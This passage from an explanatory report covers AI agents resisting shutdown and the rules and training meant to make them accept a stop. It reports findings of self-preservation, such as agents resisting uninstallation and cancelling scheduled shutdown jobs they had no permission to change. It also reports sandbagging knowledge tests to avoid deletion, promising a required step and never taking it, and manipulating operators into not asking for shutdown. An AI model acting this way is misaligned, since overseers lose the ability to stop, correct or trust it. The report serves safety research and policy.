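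In the scenarios, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score on a knowledge test would lead to their deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain that difference. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Some resistance thus seems to be about the agent's own fate, and some about the task or the people who depend on it.

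### Rules that require models to accept a stop

Developers have begun to put acceptance of shutdown into their written rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In October, OpenAI revised its own rules, the Model Spec, which now include a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*).

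OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also says the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The clinic's notes show how the two aims can conflict, since an agent might judge that stopping would hurt patients. A clear rule can settle in advance whether the agent should stop anyway or raise the problem first.

A written rule changes nothing until developers train models to follow it, and training can make models either more or less willing to accept shutdown. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more RLHF expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on answers that defended the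 models' continued operation, and the models then made similar arguments in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. Training on examples of accepting shutdown should be able to teach models to accept it.

Developers could counteract rewards for finishing tasks by including tasks in which an authorised order to stop arrives halfway and the agent earns the reward by obeying it. They would need to score what the agent does as well as what it writes, because in 35% of the cases of resistance that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

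Such training can make resistance rare but, as with other bad answers, can't rule it out. An operator can avoid this problem by stopping the model from outside, either by ending the program that runs it or by withdrawing the agent's access to other systems. This works however the model responds, and the operator doesn't have to convince the model that the order is genuine.

This works only if the agent has no access to the controls. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of their scenarios in which the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent prevented it. Agents resisted in 35% of these runs and blocked the outcome in fewer than half of those cases. When they had to carry out the step themselves, they resisted in 30% of runs and blocked the outcome in 82% of those cases. Some agents cancelled the scheduled job, which they could not have done without permission to change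 the schedule.

People also have to decide to use the stop. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would look fully compliant in their tests. A sudden stop can also leave a database half updated or a customer's order half processed. An agent that accepts the stop can clean up first, so an operator who has time may prefer to ask it to finish safely and cut it off only if it doesn't.
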